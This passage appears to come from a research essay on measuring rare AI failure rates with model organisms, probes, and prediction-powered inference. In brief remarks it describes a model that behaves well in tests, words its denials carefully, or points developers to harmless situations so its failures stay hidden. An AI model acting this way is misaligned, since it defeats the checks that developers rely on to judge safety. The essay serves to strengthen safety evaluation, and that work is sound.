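To measure how much two checks' failures overlap, the developer has to run both on the same organisms. If each check misses 5% and they fail independently, both should miss the same organism one time in 400. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is that low takes about 1,200 organisms without a joint miss, instead of the 60 needed to show a 5% miss rate for one check. The organisms would also have to be good at hiding from both checks, which makes them harder to build. Choosing checks that fail for different reasons should help. A probe that reads activations may catch a model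 that words its denials carefully and behaves well in tests, although it could still miss such a model if the model isn't actively thinking about defection.

### Using answers to choose tests

A developer can use the model's answer to decide which situations to test, and treat only the test results as evidence of safety. If the answer is wrong, the developer wastes some tests but doesn't reach a false conclusion.

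Suppose the overall failure rate p is one in a million. The model flags 1% of situations as risky, and 90% of the failures occur in them. The failure rate in those situations is 90 in a million, so about 33,000 tests there have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The developer would need about 3 million tests of randomly chosen situations for the same chance.

Asking the model where to test helps a developer find failures far more than it helps show that there are none. If all 33,000 tests are clean, the developer has bounded the failure rate in only 1% of deployment, and bounding it in the other 99% still takes almost 3 million tests. A model trying to hide its failures could also point to harmless situations, so the developer should always run some of its tests on situations chosen at random.

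The developer can estimate an overall rate from such tests by measuring the rate in each group of situations and weighting it by the group's share of deployment. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applied this idea to AI raters whose scores stand in for human labels, and found that grouping the cases by the raters' own predictions worked well. The method's statistical guarantees hold only for large samples, and the grouping doesn't help if the predictions are uninformative.

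That last condition is a serious one for self-reports, which barely tracked measured rates when models saw only a description. But when Blandfort and Pawar had models make paired comparisons, still without seeing any test items, the correlation with measured rates rose from +0.04 to +0.22. A developer choosing where to test needs only a ranking of situations, so comparisons may be the better way to ask.

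### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have another way to combine a few expensive measurements with many cheap predictions. In prediction-powered inference, the developer asks the model to predict the outcome in a large number of situations but tests only some of them. The estimated failure rate is

average outcome in the tests + λ × (average prediction over all situations − average prediction over the tested ones)

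If the model predicts fewer failures than usual in the tested situations, the second term raises the estimate to compensate. The number λ controls how much weight the predictions get. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. If the model understates every rate by the same amount, the estimate doesn't change, because the error appears in both averages and cancels out.

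The number of tests saved depends on the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With the best λ and a practically unlimited supply of predictions, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation. Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of 0.24 when models saw the exact test items. At that correlation, the variance would fall by about 6%, so 94 tests combined with predictions would give as precise an estimate as 100 tests alone. However, the 0.24 describes rates across conditions, and the correlation for single episodes could be quite different. To halve the number of tests, the developer would need a correlation of about 0.71.

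Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that using the predictions can make the estimate worse when there are very few tests, because the developer has to estimate λ from those same tests. For outcomes that follow a bell curve, they prove that the predictions help only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of tests. A correlation of 0.24 therefore starts to help at 20 tests. If the developer instead estimates λ on one half of the tests and applies it to the other, the same correlation needs about 40 tests to help. The simpler version needs fewer tests, but its confidence intervals can be too narrow, which the split version avoids. In an experiment with 20 labeled cases, the simpler version's intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

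A developer with thousands of tests can ignore these minimums, but if failures are rare, every test may be clean. All the outcomes are then zero and show no correlation with the predictions, so the estimated λ is also zero and the predictions drop out of the formula.

Even excellent predictions would barely reduce the variance of the estimated failure rate. Suppose the model could flag every episode that would end in catastrophe, along with only 1% of the harmless ones. With a failure rate of one in a million, there would be about 10,000 false flags for each correct one. The correlation between flags and failures would be only about 0.01, so the variance would fall by about 0.01%. But a developer who used the same flags to choose tests would find failures about 100 times as fast.
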